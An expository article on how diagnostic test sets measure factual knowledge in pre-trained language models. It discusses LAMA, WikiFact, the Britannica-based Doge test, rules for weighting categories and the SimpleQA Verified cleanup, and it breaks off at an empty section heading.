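# Diagnostic test sets for factual knowledge in pre-trained language models

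## What a diagnostic test of factual knowledge measures

Developers use a diagnostic test set for factual knowledge to find out which subjects a language model knows well and which it does not. The set is a collection of items sorted by subject. Each item has a short question or unfinished statement, the correct answer and, in multiple choice, some wrong answers. Developers test a model on the items after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from general text, and count the correct answers in each subject. The counts help them decide, among other things, what text to add before they train the next model.

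### How a model picks up facts

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Pre-training runs it over a very large body of writing, the pre-training corpus, and at every position the model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, write the quantity that training minimises as

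L(θ) = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in all the documents, and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula has no separate term for facts. But a model can give "Kampala" a high probability after "The capital of Uganda is" only if its weights carry that fact in some form, so facts come in as a by-product of predicting words.

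Language models learn facts gradually during pretraining. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 write passages about invented things, such as a fortieth government of Mars, and added them to the training data of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. In one condition, the same passage appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps. After each step, the team measured the probability the model gave to a phrase that completed a statement about the passage. The probability jumped after every exposure and then fell while the model trained on other text, but part of each small gain remained, and these remainders added up. A fact that appears too rarely may therefore lose each gain before the next exposure, however long training goes on. Chang and colleagues call the longest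 interval between exposures that still allows learning a "learnability threshold", a hypothesis they extrapolated from forgetting curves for invented facts.

Studies of real facts are consistent with this. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model through training and found that a fact's frequency in the corpus was the main influence on whether the model recalled it. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models keep learning and forgetting facts throughout pre-training. Lee and colleagues found that variety matters too. They replaced some repetitions of a document with blog posts, textbook passages and question-and-answer pages on the same content, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models with at least seven billion parameters then recalled the original document better, but a one-billion-parameter model gained little.

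Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish knowing a fact from memorising a sentence. A model that can only reproduce the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised it, while a model that knows the fact can use it in other wordings too. The researchers trained small models on biographies of invented people and tested them on sentence patterns that training had never paired with the person in question. The models learned in three phases. They first picked up the overall distribution of details such as birthplaces and employers, then stopped improving for a while, and only afterwards began to attach the right birthplace to the right person. A model in the middle phase will complete a biography with a plausible city that is no better than a guess.

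### Fact triples and parametric knowledge

Test builders usually start from fact triples. A triple states a fact in three parts, a head, a relation and a tail: (Uganda, has capital, Kampala). A knowledge base, such as the public database Wikidata, is a large store of triples. Removing the head or the tail turns a triple into a test item with a known answer. The relation need not come from a fixed list. *Pre-training and Diagnosing Knowledge Base Completion Models* (Kocijan, Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2024) uses triples such as (Nelson Mandela, first black president of, South Africa) in its test set, Doge. Doge is the main example in the sections below.

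A diagnostic test of factual knowledge measures parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can state from its own weights, without search or supplied documents. Many current products search the web, but the test forbids it because a score obtained with search mixes what the model knows with how well it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed the search tools from several models on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web-searching agents, and found differences that the scores with search could not show. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without tools and gained 49.4 points from search, while MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools but gained only 28.5 points.

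*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how Yandex tests AliceAI on short factual questions without search, even though the finished system has a search tool. One reason it gives is that a model needs some knowledge of a field to write good queries. It also reports that a smaller model with search clearly beat a larger one without it. A closed-book score is thus a poor guide to how often the finished product will answer correctly, but a much better guide to what the model learned from its corpus.

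### One fact in three forms

The capital of Uganda can become a test item in at least three ways.

| Form | What the model receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What is the capital of Uganda? | The model writes "Kampala" |
| Fill-in-the-blank | The capital of Uganda is ___ | "Kampala" is the model's most probable completion |
| Multiple choice | The same statement with four endings: Thimphu, Kampala, Buenos Aires, Bandar Seri Begawan | The ending "Kampala" scores highest of the four |

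The multiple-choice version comes from *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024). *BEAR* writes out a full sentence for each option and computes its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text. The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer, so the model is never asked to choose. In the paper's illustration, the sentence with the correct answer, Kampala, gets −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8, so the model gets the item right. The margin over the runner-up is small. If the logarithms are natural, a gap of 0.9 makes the Kampala sentence about two and a half times as probable as the Bandar Seri Begawan one.

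A model may answer correctly when a fact is tested with one form of question and fail with another. The simplest reason is guessing, which succeeds a quarter of the time with four options but almost never when any word is possible. Recognising an answer also differs from producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and tested them repeatedly during training, both with open questions and by asking whether a proposed answer was right. Every model could check answers before it could produce them. For a time, a model could confirm facts well above chance while producing almost none of them.

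Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on the direction of the question. A model that correctly names the capital of Uganda may fail when asked which country has Kampala as its capital. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from a list.

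The share of facts a model "knows" depends on how knowing is defined, and definitions differ a good deal. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known if more than half of the model's gradable answers are correct on each of four questions, two in each direction. The older standard, from 2019, was one correct word in one sentence. The same model will count as knowing fewer facts under the stricter rule, and scores from tests with different forms are not comparable.

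### Diagnosis and ranking

Most published tests of knowledge serve as leaderboards, ranking models by a single score. *Thomson* (2026) describes a typical current example, SimpleQA Verified, which consists of 1,000 open questions on science, politics, art, sports and other subjects. Models answer without tools, and the headline score combines correctness with willingness to answer. A diagnostic test instead gives a score for each area of knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues had in mind a person assembling training data who wants to know "where collecting more data could be beneficial", and a ranking of models is of little use for that.

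The same questions can be used to rank models and to find gaps in their knowledge, but the two purposes call for different test designs. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) built a test of 1,400 questions, in seven tiers of obscurity, to estimate the size of models from how many facts they know. The test has to place models on a single scale, so Li discarded any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, reasoning that such questions are probably ambiguous. This is sensible for ranking, but a developer looking for gaps would want to inspect those questions first, because some of them may be about a subject that the stronger model's corpus covers badly.

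To diagnose gaps in factual knowledge, the AliceAI team retrieved web pages that would help with benchmark questions, confirmed in training experiments that adding them raised the factual scores, and checked whether the corpus already contained them. A missing page suggests a gap in collection, while a page already in the corpus suggests that training failed to absorb its content. Once a developer has added pages chosen to answer particular questions, the model's score on those questions is no longer a good measure of its knowledge of the rest of the subject. The developer then needs a new set of questions to test whether the added pages improved the model's knowledge more broadly.

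### LAMA and WikiFact

The method goes back to LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues presented in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They mainly tested BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so a fill-in-the-blank test was a natural fit. For each relation, the team wrote one sentence pattern by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", put the head of a triple in the first slot and left the second for the model to fill. The model then ranked about 21,000 candidate words, the vocabulary shared by all the tested models. A fact counted as known if the correct word ranked first. The team left out answers longer than one token.

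The largest part of LAMA, T-REx, covers 41 relations from Wikidata, with at most 1,000 facts each. The larger version of BERT did best of the six language models, ranking the right word first for 32.3% of facts on average. A conventional system that extracts facts from sentences reached 33.8%, but it was given the relevant sentences and help identifying the entities. The paper's surprising result was that BERT came so close without special training.

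The figure needs careful interpretation, though. LAMA's answers are so heavily skewed towards a few common ones that giving the most frequent answer for each relation, whatever the subject, would have scored 22.0%. BERT's errors were often of the right type, as in the second phase that Zucchet and colleagues describe. For example, it ranked EMI first as the singer Joe Cocker's record label and the correct answer, Capitol, fourth. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might be relying on which names often occur together.

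WikiFact, part of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), moved the method closer to diagnosis. Its builders chose 12 domains, including law, economics and biomedicine, and represented each with several Wikidata relations, 86 in all. They sampled 1,000 triples per relation. In the fact-completion task, the model received five solved examples and then generated the missing part of a fact to finish a sentence. Any accepted name for a correct answer counted. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored 38.5%, but scores varied widely by relation. Three models exceeded 60% on naming the plaintiff in a court case, while none reached 15% on naming the discoverer or inventor of something.

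Both tests are now obsolete for frontier models. Calderon and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 the text of a Wikipedia article up to the missing fact and asked for the fact, which the models supplied in 95 to 98% of cases. LAMA is still used as a quick check on small models. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) shows what it measures by comparing models trained on ordinary text with models trained on anonymised text. A model with three billion weights scored 40.3% on LAMA after training on ordinary text and 3.8% after training on anonymised text.

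### Why one total can mislead

A total score can go wrong in three ways, and most of the craft of building a diagnostic test consists in dealing with them.

Coverage is uneven because a test samples only the subjects its builders thought of, in the amounts they happened to collect. WikiFact drew the same number of triples for every relation, so domains for which its builders had picked more relations got more items. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, but only 68.4% of a random sample of claims from these articles proved true. The sources could neither confirm nor refute another 30.5%, so the models were making many statements on subjects that no existing test covers.

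A score can also reflect contamination, which is exposure during training to test items or close copies of them, including reworded versions. Contamination raises the score above what the model's knowledge alone would produce. Text that merely states the fact is not contamination, since the test is supposed to detect learning from such text, but the boundary can be hard to draw. Contamination may also affect some subjects more than others. If the leaked items are mostly about sport, the test will overstate the model's knowledge of sport more than its knowledge of other subjects.

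The last is averaging over unlike categories, where a category is a broad area of knowledge with its own score. A pooled score is the accuracy over all items, so larger categories count for more. An equal-weight average is the mean of the category scores. Wiland and colleagues pool their items, while Petroni and colleagues took the mean over relations. BERT's result on T-REx shows how much the choice matters. It scored 74.5% on the two relations that pair each head with one tail, such as capitals, 34.2% on the 23 relations where many heads share a tail, and 24.3% on the 16 where both sides can have several partners. Averaging over all 41 relations gives the familiar 32.3%, but counting the three kinds of relation equally gives 44.3% for the same answers.

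## A complete example: the Doge test built from Encyclopaedia Britannica

The rules for building Doge (Diagnostics of Open knowledge Graph Embeddings) address coverage, contamination and averaging. *Impact of Pre-training on Background Knowledge and Societal Bias*, Kocijan's 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis, presented a first version with 600 general-knowledge items. Kocijan and colleagues expanded that part to 1,800 items in a January 2024 preprint, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that April. Five smaller parts test whether a model answers consistently when a synonym replaces a word, whether it does so when the relation is reversed, whether it can combine a new fact with one it has already learned, whether it associates occupations with men's or women's names, and whether those associations survive contrary evidence.

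### Building the items

The online Encyclopaedia Britannica sorts its articles into 12 categories, from Geography & Travel to Visual Arts, and divides each into subcategories, such as physics, mathematics, biology and chemistry within Science. Kocijan and colleagues collected 150 facts per category, spread nearly evenly across all its subcategories. They curated the items themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers because they wanted the facts to be correct and well written.

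The source articles for the Doge test came only from the lists of featured articles that Britannica shows for each subcategory. This was meant to test general knowledge and exclude obscure facts, and it left Britannica's editors to judge what is general. No article supplied more than one fact, which made the set more varied, since a long article on one famous person could otherwise have filled much of a subcategory.

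A team member picked each fact by hand and wrote it in the form that an automatic extraction program would have produced, keeping the article's words unless they were unclear or ambiguous. Half the items leave out the head of the triple and half leave out the tail. The paper gives no reason for the even split, but researchers in this field routinely test models in both directions.

Each item has ten answers, exactly one of which is correct. In most tests of knowledge base completion, the model must rank every entity in the knowledge base, and some of the supposedly wrong ones turn out to be right. With only ten options, the builders could check that just one was correct. They took the nine wrong answers from the same article or from other articles in the same subcategory, so that all ten would be relevant to the question. They also removed words such as "a" and "an", or used them so that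 they did not rule out any option.

The team did not use English Wikipedia because so many training corpora and test sets already draw on it. It is doubtful that avoiding Wikipedia still keeps a test separate from the training data of models trained on much of the web.

Kocijan and colleagues report a score for each category but no total. Each category has 150 items, so none would dominate a total by its size. Subcategories differ in size because each category's 150 items are divided among however many subcategories Britannica has there. Baseball, for example, has more items than the Middle Ages. The released items carry subcategory labels, but the team judged the subcategories too small for conclusive scores. It also warned that the set leans towards the West, and the United States in particular, because Britannica featured more articles about those places. The team did not consider this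 a problem for its own experiments, which used only English sources, but advised caution in other cultural settings.

### The Nelson Mandela item

One item is the triple (Nelson Mandela, first black president of, ?), with its tail missing. The candidate answers are the correct one, South Africa, and nine wrong ones: China, Cuba, Japan, Vietnam, the United Kingdom, the United States, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and the United Nations.

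The model receives ten complete triples, one for each option, and scores each triple independently. Sorting the scores gives the rank of the correct answer, South Africa. If it ranks third, the item counts as a miss for Hits@1, the share of items on which the correct answer ranks first. The item also contributes 3 to the mean rank (MR) and 1/3 to the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the rank. A model that guessed at random would have a Hits@1 of .10, an MR of 5.5 and an MRR of about .29.

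Nine of the ten options are countries, past or present, so a model that knows only that the answer must be a country can rule out only the United Nations. The most tempting wrong answer is probably the United States, because so much text connects the words "first black president" with Barack Obama. But a model could also rank South Africa first only because its name often appears near Mandela's, without having learned that he was its president. *Can We Predict New Facts with Open Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (Broscheit, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2020) reports that similar shortcuts, in which a model predicts the answer from the head alone or the relation alone, can distort test results. One correct answer about Mandela is therefore weak evidence, which is one reason to ask 150 questions in a category.

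### The three models

Kocijan and colleagues ran Doge on three knowledge base completion (KBC) models: TuckER, ConvE and 5★E. A KBC model takes a triple and returns a score that should be high for true triples and low for false ones. It cannot write text or follow instructions. A single graphics processor was enough to train each of the three models.

Most KBC models store a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every entity in their training data, so they cannot process names that are not in that data. Kocijan and colleagues added a text encoder. It looks up a vector for each word in a name, and a small recurrent network then processes these vectors in order and combines them into one. The same method turns relations into vectors. The pre-trained models could therefore score Britannica's wording without further training on Doge.

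Write v_h, v_r and v_t for the vectors of the head, relation and tail. The models combine them in different ways:

- TuckER multiplies the three vectors with a learned three-dimensional array of weights, W. The score is Σ W_ijk (v_h)_i (v_t)_j (v_r)_k, summed over all i, j and k.
- ConvE passes v_h and v_r through a convolutional network, f, whose output should resemble the vector of the right tail. The score is f(v_h, v_r) · v_t + b_t, where b_t is an adjustment for that particular tail.
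- 5★E represents each relation as a set of Möbius transformations, which are maps of the form z → (az + b)/(cz + d) on the complex numbers. A good relation moves the head close to the tail. 5★E has no weights that all relations share.

All three predict tails, so to fill in a missing head, the team reversed the triple and put "inverse of" before the relation. For example, (?, r, t) became (t, inverse of r, ?).

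### OLPBENCH, the training data

The models learned their facts from OLPBENCH, which Broscheit and colleagues built from triples that a program extracted from English Wikipedia sentences. It contains about 30 million triples, with 2.5 million different names for people, places and things and a million different relation phrases. The full data, 7.9 gigabytes uncompressed, are available from the University of Mannheim's *OLPBENCH* page.

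The collection is "open", meaning nobody has merged different names for the same thing. "NBC", "NBC-TV" and "NBC Television" are separate entries, and so are "is in" and "located in". The statements also vary in quality. (terry venables, is manager of, fc barcelona) is clear, though it was true only for a few years, while (mike conway, is teammate of, toyota) looks like a garbled extraction.

OLPBENCH has its own test, in which a model completes triples such as (NBC-TV, has office in, ?) and any name for the right city counts as correct. Because Wikipedia repeats facts in many wordings, removing a test triple from the training data does not remove the fact. Broscheit and colleagues therefore prepared three versions of the training data:

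| Version | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Simple | The test triple itself |
| Basic | Also its reversal, and the same triple with other names for the two entities |
| Thorough | Also triples that link the two entities by any other relation, and triples that give the fact away inside a single phrase |

An example of the last kind is (Liverpool defender J. Smith, kicked, the ball), which reveals the test triple (J. Smith, is defender of, Liverpool). The thorough version has 196,717 fewer triples than the basic one.

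Kocijan and colleagues trained on the thorough version. Its filter checks only against OLPBENCH's test triples, so a fact in Doge may also be in the training data if Wikipedia states it. Such overlap does not count as contamination.

On OLPBENCH's own test, the three models ranked about 2.4 million names and placed a correct one in the top ten for only 8.6% to 10.1% of the questions. They did have what Kocijan and colleagues call "approximate knowledge". On ReVerb20K, a smaller test with about 11,000 names, pre-training improved the average position of the correct answer from 4,795 to 1,422 for 5★E, yet the model almost never put that answer in the top ten. If Doge had required models of this quality to search a full list, the scores would have been close to zero in every category, too low to show much about the differences between them. Doge offers ten options instead, which lets partial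 knowledge affect the score.

### Results by category

The table gives Hits@1 for each model, with categories ordered by 5★E's score. The last column gives 5★E's mean rank (lower is better).

| Category | TuckER | ConvE | 5★E | Mean rank of 5★E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography & Travel | .43 | .46 | .57 | 2.40 |
| Politics, Law & Government | .35 | .36 | .50 | 2.79 |
| World History | .30 | .42 | .46 | 2.55 |
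| Literature | .33 | .37 | .45 | 3.08 |
| Philosophy & Religion | .37 | .34 | .43 | 3.01 |
| Technology | .35 | .34 | .43 | 3.13 |
| Science | .32 | .23 | .41 | 3.28 |
| Sports & Recreation | .25 | .27 | .41 | 3.02 |
| Visual Arts | .28 | .32 | .40 | 3.50 |
| Entertainment & Pop Culture | .31 | .33 | .39 | 3.40 |
| Health & Medicine | .27 | .27 | .39 | 3.18 |
| Lifestyles & Social Issues | .36 | .39 | .39 | 3.25 |

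Every score is well above the .10 expected from guessing. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the models "seem to cover all major areas of knowledge decently". The scores do show that OLPBENCH has no large gap at the level of these 12 categories, but "decently" is generous, because even the best model missed more than half the items in ten of them. With 150 items per category, the difference between .39 and .41 is only three questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

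The paper also describes the models as fairly consistent in which categories they score well on, and attributes this to their common training data. Geography is the best category for all three, and the category scores of any two models have a correlation of about 0.7, but without Geography the correlations fall below 0.5. World History is ConvE's second-best category but only TuckER's ninth, and Science is ConvE's worst by a clear margin. A developer could safely infer from these results that OLPBENCH is strong on geography. The order of the other categories varies a good deal between models, so it is a less reliable guide to the contents of the corpus.

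### Two problems in the published results

In the 2024 preprint's results table, 5★E has the highest Hits@1 in 11 categories and ties with ConvE in the twelfth, Lifestyles & Social Issues. ConvE is ahead of 5★E only on mean rank in that category, by 3.21 to 3.25. These results contradict the statement in the preprint's text that ConvE "seems to often outperform other models in most categories".

The sentence is almost certainly left over from the thesis, where it was correct. Kocijan found there that ConvE had the highest Hits@1 in eight of the 12 categories on the original 600 items. A later passage of the preprint, about synonyms, even refers to the "comparably better performance" of 5★E on Doge.

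It is harder to say why the order changed. The models' OLPBENCH scores are identical in both works, so they are probably the same models, and the difference must come from the items unless one of the tables is wrong. On the original items, ConvE averaged about 44% and 5★E about 41%. If the larger set includes all of those items, ConvE answered roughly 30% of the 1,200 new ones correctly and 5★E roughly 45%. That gap is too large to be luck, and Kocijan and colleagues do not explain it. This matters to anyone using Doge to choose between models, because the winner changed when the test grew, even though its builders followed nearly the same rules both times.

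The second problem is that TuckER's rows for Politics and Technology are identical on all three measures (a mean rank of 3.45, an MRR of .532 and a Hits@1 of .35). The two rows differ in the thesis. Two unrelated sets of 150 questions could produce the same three numbers by chance, but a copying error is much more likely, and it would mean that at least one of TuckER's scores for these categories is wrong. The preprint lists a public repository for its code and data, and rerunning TuckER on the 300 items would show whether the scores are correct. The conclusions about coverage do not depend on TuckER's scores, since ConvE and 5★E also score well above chance in both categories.

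### Comparison with standard KBC benchmarks

Researchers usually make a KBC benchmark by splitting an existing knowledge base at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Kocijan points out that test facts can then closely resemble training facts, so some overfitting improves a model's score. He saw signs of this during training, when a model's mean rank had often begun to worsen by the time it reached its best MRR on held-out facts. Doge's facts come from a different source and can differ considerably from anything in OLPBENCH, so a model has to generalise further.

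From this, Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the existing benchmarks cover only one specific situation and may reward models that generalise less well. Their evidence was that ConvE did best on Doge although it often ranked last of the three elsewhere. The 2024 table removes most of that support. 5★E leads both on Doge and on WN18RR, a standard benchmark of relations between words, where its MRR is .491 against .468 for TuckER and .427 for ConvE. The three are practically level on FB15K237, a benchmark of general facts. The remaining mismatch is that ConvE has a better mean rank than TuckER in ten of Doge's 12 categories, while TuckER is clearly ahead on WN18RR. The objection to random splits is still reasonable, but the main support for it is now how the benchmarks are built, rather than Doge's results.

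### Doge and large language models

No one appears to have published a run of Doge on a large language model, though it would be easy to do. Kocijan and colleagues intended the set for any model that can answer without further training, and a researcher could write out each of the ten triples as a sentence and compare their log-likelihoods, as Wiland and colleagues did with *BEAR*. The run would also take little compute. Doge's general-knowledge part has 18,000 combinations to score, while the ReVerb45K test, with 5,400 triples and about 27,000 possible answers, has nearly 150 million even if the model predicts only tails. Kocijan and colleagues ruled out KG-BERT, a language model that judges one triple at a time, for their larger benchmarks because they estimated that one pass through the ReVerb45K test would take over 14 days on one processor.

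The questions are probably too easy for the leading models of 2026. Models that can supply almost any missing fact from a Wikipedia article should have little trouble choosing among ten answers about a featured topic, and 12 scores close to 100% would not help find gaps in their knowledge. Doge would be more useful for testing small models, or for tracking a larger one early in pre-training.

Other tests suggest that much larger models also do better on some subjects than others. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports scores for 30 language models on French trivia questions in 24 categories. History and geography had the highest averages. Music, films, people and news were harder, and 18 of the models scored below 50% on them. Larger models did better overall but still had the gap. The pattern resembles 5★E's results, in which Geography was at the top and Entertainment near the bottom.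 This may be due as much to the questions as to the models, because trivia writers and encyclopedia editors may both choose easier facts in geography than in popular culture.

Doge may also not report the hardest subject separately. In *Encyclo-K* (2025), agriculture was the most difficult domain for recent language models. The best of them, GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting, scored 56.25% there, while OpenAI's o3 reached 75.23% in education. *Encyclo-K* suggests that training corpora may contain little agricultural expertise, or that the subject depends on practical knowledge that varies by region. None of Britannica's 12 main categories is devoted to agriculture, so a model trained on a corpus with the same weakness could still score respectably in all of them on Doge.

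## Dividing general knowledge into categories and filling them evenly

General knowledge has no natural divisions, so a test that covers it evenly needs a list of categories and a rule for how many items each category gets. The list and the rule can come from different places. For example, Doge takes its 12 categories from Britannica but gives each one 150 items, regardless of how many articles Britannica has on it.

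### Four weighting rules

Most builders follow one of four rules or combine several of them.

| Items per category | Suits | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Comparing categories to find gaps | How much each category matters in use |
| In proportion to what people ask | Estimating how often users will get a correct answer | Subjects that few users ask about |
| In proportion to economic weight | Choosing a model for paid work | Knowledge that earns no wages |
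| In proportion to an encyclopedia's contents | Estimating how much of a reference work a model has absorbed | Everyday facts that encyclopedias leave out |

Equal numbers of items suit diagnosis because they make the category scores about equally precise. At an accuracy near 50%, 150 items give a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A minor category with only 2% of the items in an 1,800-item test would have 36 items and a margin of about 16 points. Developers can also reweight the scores of equal categories afterwards to suit a product, though reweighting cannot make up for too few items in a category. On Doge, 5★E scored .57 in Geography and .39 in Health, an average of .48. If a product's users asked about health nine times as often as about geography, the weighted average would be .41.

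A weakness of this rule is that the result depends on how the builders define the categories. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) divides MMLU into 57 subjects with at least 100 test questions each. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources such as practice exams, so the supply of exam questions shaped the list of subjects. Psychology appears at both high-school and professional level, so it counts twice. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) classifies 19 of the subjects as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 7 as medicine and 4 as business. Even with the same number of questions in every subject, STEM would make up a third of the test.

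Company logs show what people ask, but the most common questions are too easy to make a good test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a Google test of 2,104 short questions that reflect the interests of many users. Models must give, for example, the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene and the hometown of the musician Kevin Abstract. Choosing topics by user interest alone would have filled the test with popular, easy ones, so the team took the least frequent topics that qualified. It then kept only questions that five open models all got wrong and whose answers Wikipedia contains. The remaining questions still interest users, but their proportions no longer match what users ask. The test also excludes anything users want to know that Wikipedia does not cover. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes another test, WikiWebFacts.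 For one part of it, the Yandex team turned anonymised search queries into questions to add everyday information needs to encyclopedic knowledge.

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) applied the economic rule to occupations. It multiplied the number of people in each US occupation by their average wage to get the occupation's wage bill, then divided questions among 21 major occupational groups in proportion to each group's share of the total wage bill. Within each group, it started with the occupation with the largest wage bill and worked down. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) likewise chose six domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

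ORQA's 480 questions cover 116 occupations. The number of questions per occupation already followed the wage bill, so, unsurprisingly, weighting the scores by wages as well barely changed the order of the models. Scores varied widely between occupations. GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% overall but 0% for actuaries, sheet metal workers, and fish and game wardens. These zeros are weak evidence because each occupation has only about four questions. Krishnan and colleagues asked every question three times, so GPT-5.4's 11% for flight attendants could mean one correct answer in nine attempts at three questions.

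To build their test, WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and sorted them into nine topics. Such a sample tends to reproduce Wikipedia's proportions, so they later cut the candidate facts to 5,000, balancing topics and types of answer. Strict checks on the questions then removed more than half of these. Such checks can upset the balance again if questions on some topics fail more often than others.

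An encyclopedia also omits much of what people need to know. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that when sources gave two different answers for the same fact, models could recall both in 38.7% of cases for people, organisations and events, 12.0% for government and civic affairs, and 6.2% for consumer products and services. This may be because developers often repeat Wikipedia in their training data, while product prices and vote counts appear less often. A test set that used only encyclopedia categories could miss the weakest of these areas.

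### Filling the categories

Categories of equal size can still be unbalanced inside, as Kocijan and colleagues noted of Baseball and the Middle Ages in Doge. If two categories have 150 items each, but one has 6 subcategories and the other has 15, dividing the items evenly gives 25 to each subcategory in the first and 10 to each in the second. Giving every subcategory the same number would remove this imbalance, but the category with 15 subcategories would then have two and a half times as many items as the other. Builders have to choose one level to balance, and the sensible choice is the level at which they will report scores.

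The standard method, stratified sampling, is to sort the candidates into groups (strata) and draw a fixed number (the quota) at random from each. For a test with 12 categories, the procedure might work as follows.

1. Assign every candidate fact to one category and one subcategory.
2. Set the quota for each category according to the precision needed. A quota of 150 gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and it takes 600 to reduce that to 4.
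3. Divide the quota among the subcategories. With seven subcategories, each gets 21 items, and a random draw decides which three get one more.
4. Cap any other feature that could dominate the category. The builders might allow one fact per article and no more than 30 answers that are dates.
5. Draw spare facts at random, perhaps 30 for 21 places, because some will fail the checks. Replace a failed fact with a spare from the same subcategory.
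6. Count the items in every category and subcategory again after the last check.

The random draw lets the builders treat the score as an estimate for all the candidate facts in a category. Doge has quotas, but its builders picked the facts by hand, so its scores could partly reflect which facts they happened to notice.

### SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, shows how lopsided a test can become when question writers have too much freedom. It has 4,326 short questions, mostly about obscure facts. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that 119 of them asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, 8 asked about regional transport office codes in India, and 7 asked about episodes of the cartoon *South Park*. They suspect that individual writers had an incentive to produce many similar questions. Dates made up 32.8% of the answers and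 people's names 24.1%, and there were too many questions on science and technology. A model that handles dates badly would therefore get a low score for general knowledge.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research cut the set to 1,000 questions. The table lists the steps and the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions that it answered correctly.

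| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' restrictions | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
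| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Haas and colleagues looked for similar questions in two ways. They first used an embedding model, which turns each question into a vector that reflects its meaning. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and treated questions above 0.77 as duplicates. They found the questions about Colombian municipalities this way. They then used TF-IDF, which compares the exact words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. They reviewed by hand all pairs with a similarity above 0.4 and found the questions about Indian codes and *South Park* episodes. Both cutoffs are judgements about this particular set, so people building other test sets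 would need to inspect their own borderline pairs.

In the step shown in the fifth row of the table, the team removed 809 questions because the publishers of their source pages use controls that restrict how AI developers may use the content. This step was not meant to balance the set, but it could change the mix of subjects if, say, news sites restrict access more often than encyclopedias do. The team balanced the set only afterward, giving priority to answer types over topics.

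Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 55.0 to 54.0 at the balancing step. When removing surplus questions, the team preferred to keep those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Keeping hard questions tends to lower a score, while a new mix of answer types could move it in either direction, so nobody can tell from the one-point fall how balance alone affected the score. A researcher could measure this by testing the model on a balanced sample drawn at random from the 1,855 questions. In the last row, removing just 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly lowered the score by 2.8 points, which gives an idea of how strongly selection by difficulty can affect it.

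Selecting questions by difficulty can make a diagnostic test show gaps in knowledge that don't exist. Suppose builders have 200 candidate questions in science and 100 in art, want 100 of each, and test a model that can answer half the candidates in both subjects. If they trim science at random, the model will score about 50% in each. If they keep the 100 hardest science questions, its science score will probably be much lower, although its knowledge is the same. This method removes more easy questions from categories that started with more candidates.

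SimpleQA Verified ranks models by total score, so false differences between categories matter less, but the choice of models used to find hard questions may matter. Compared with the old set, scores on the new one were 3.5 points lower for GPT-4o, 4.0 lower for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 lower for Claude Sonnet 4, while most other models changed little. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped select the questions, and the other two Claude models may share some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gaps in knowledge because they come from the same family.

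### Geographic and cultural skew

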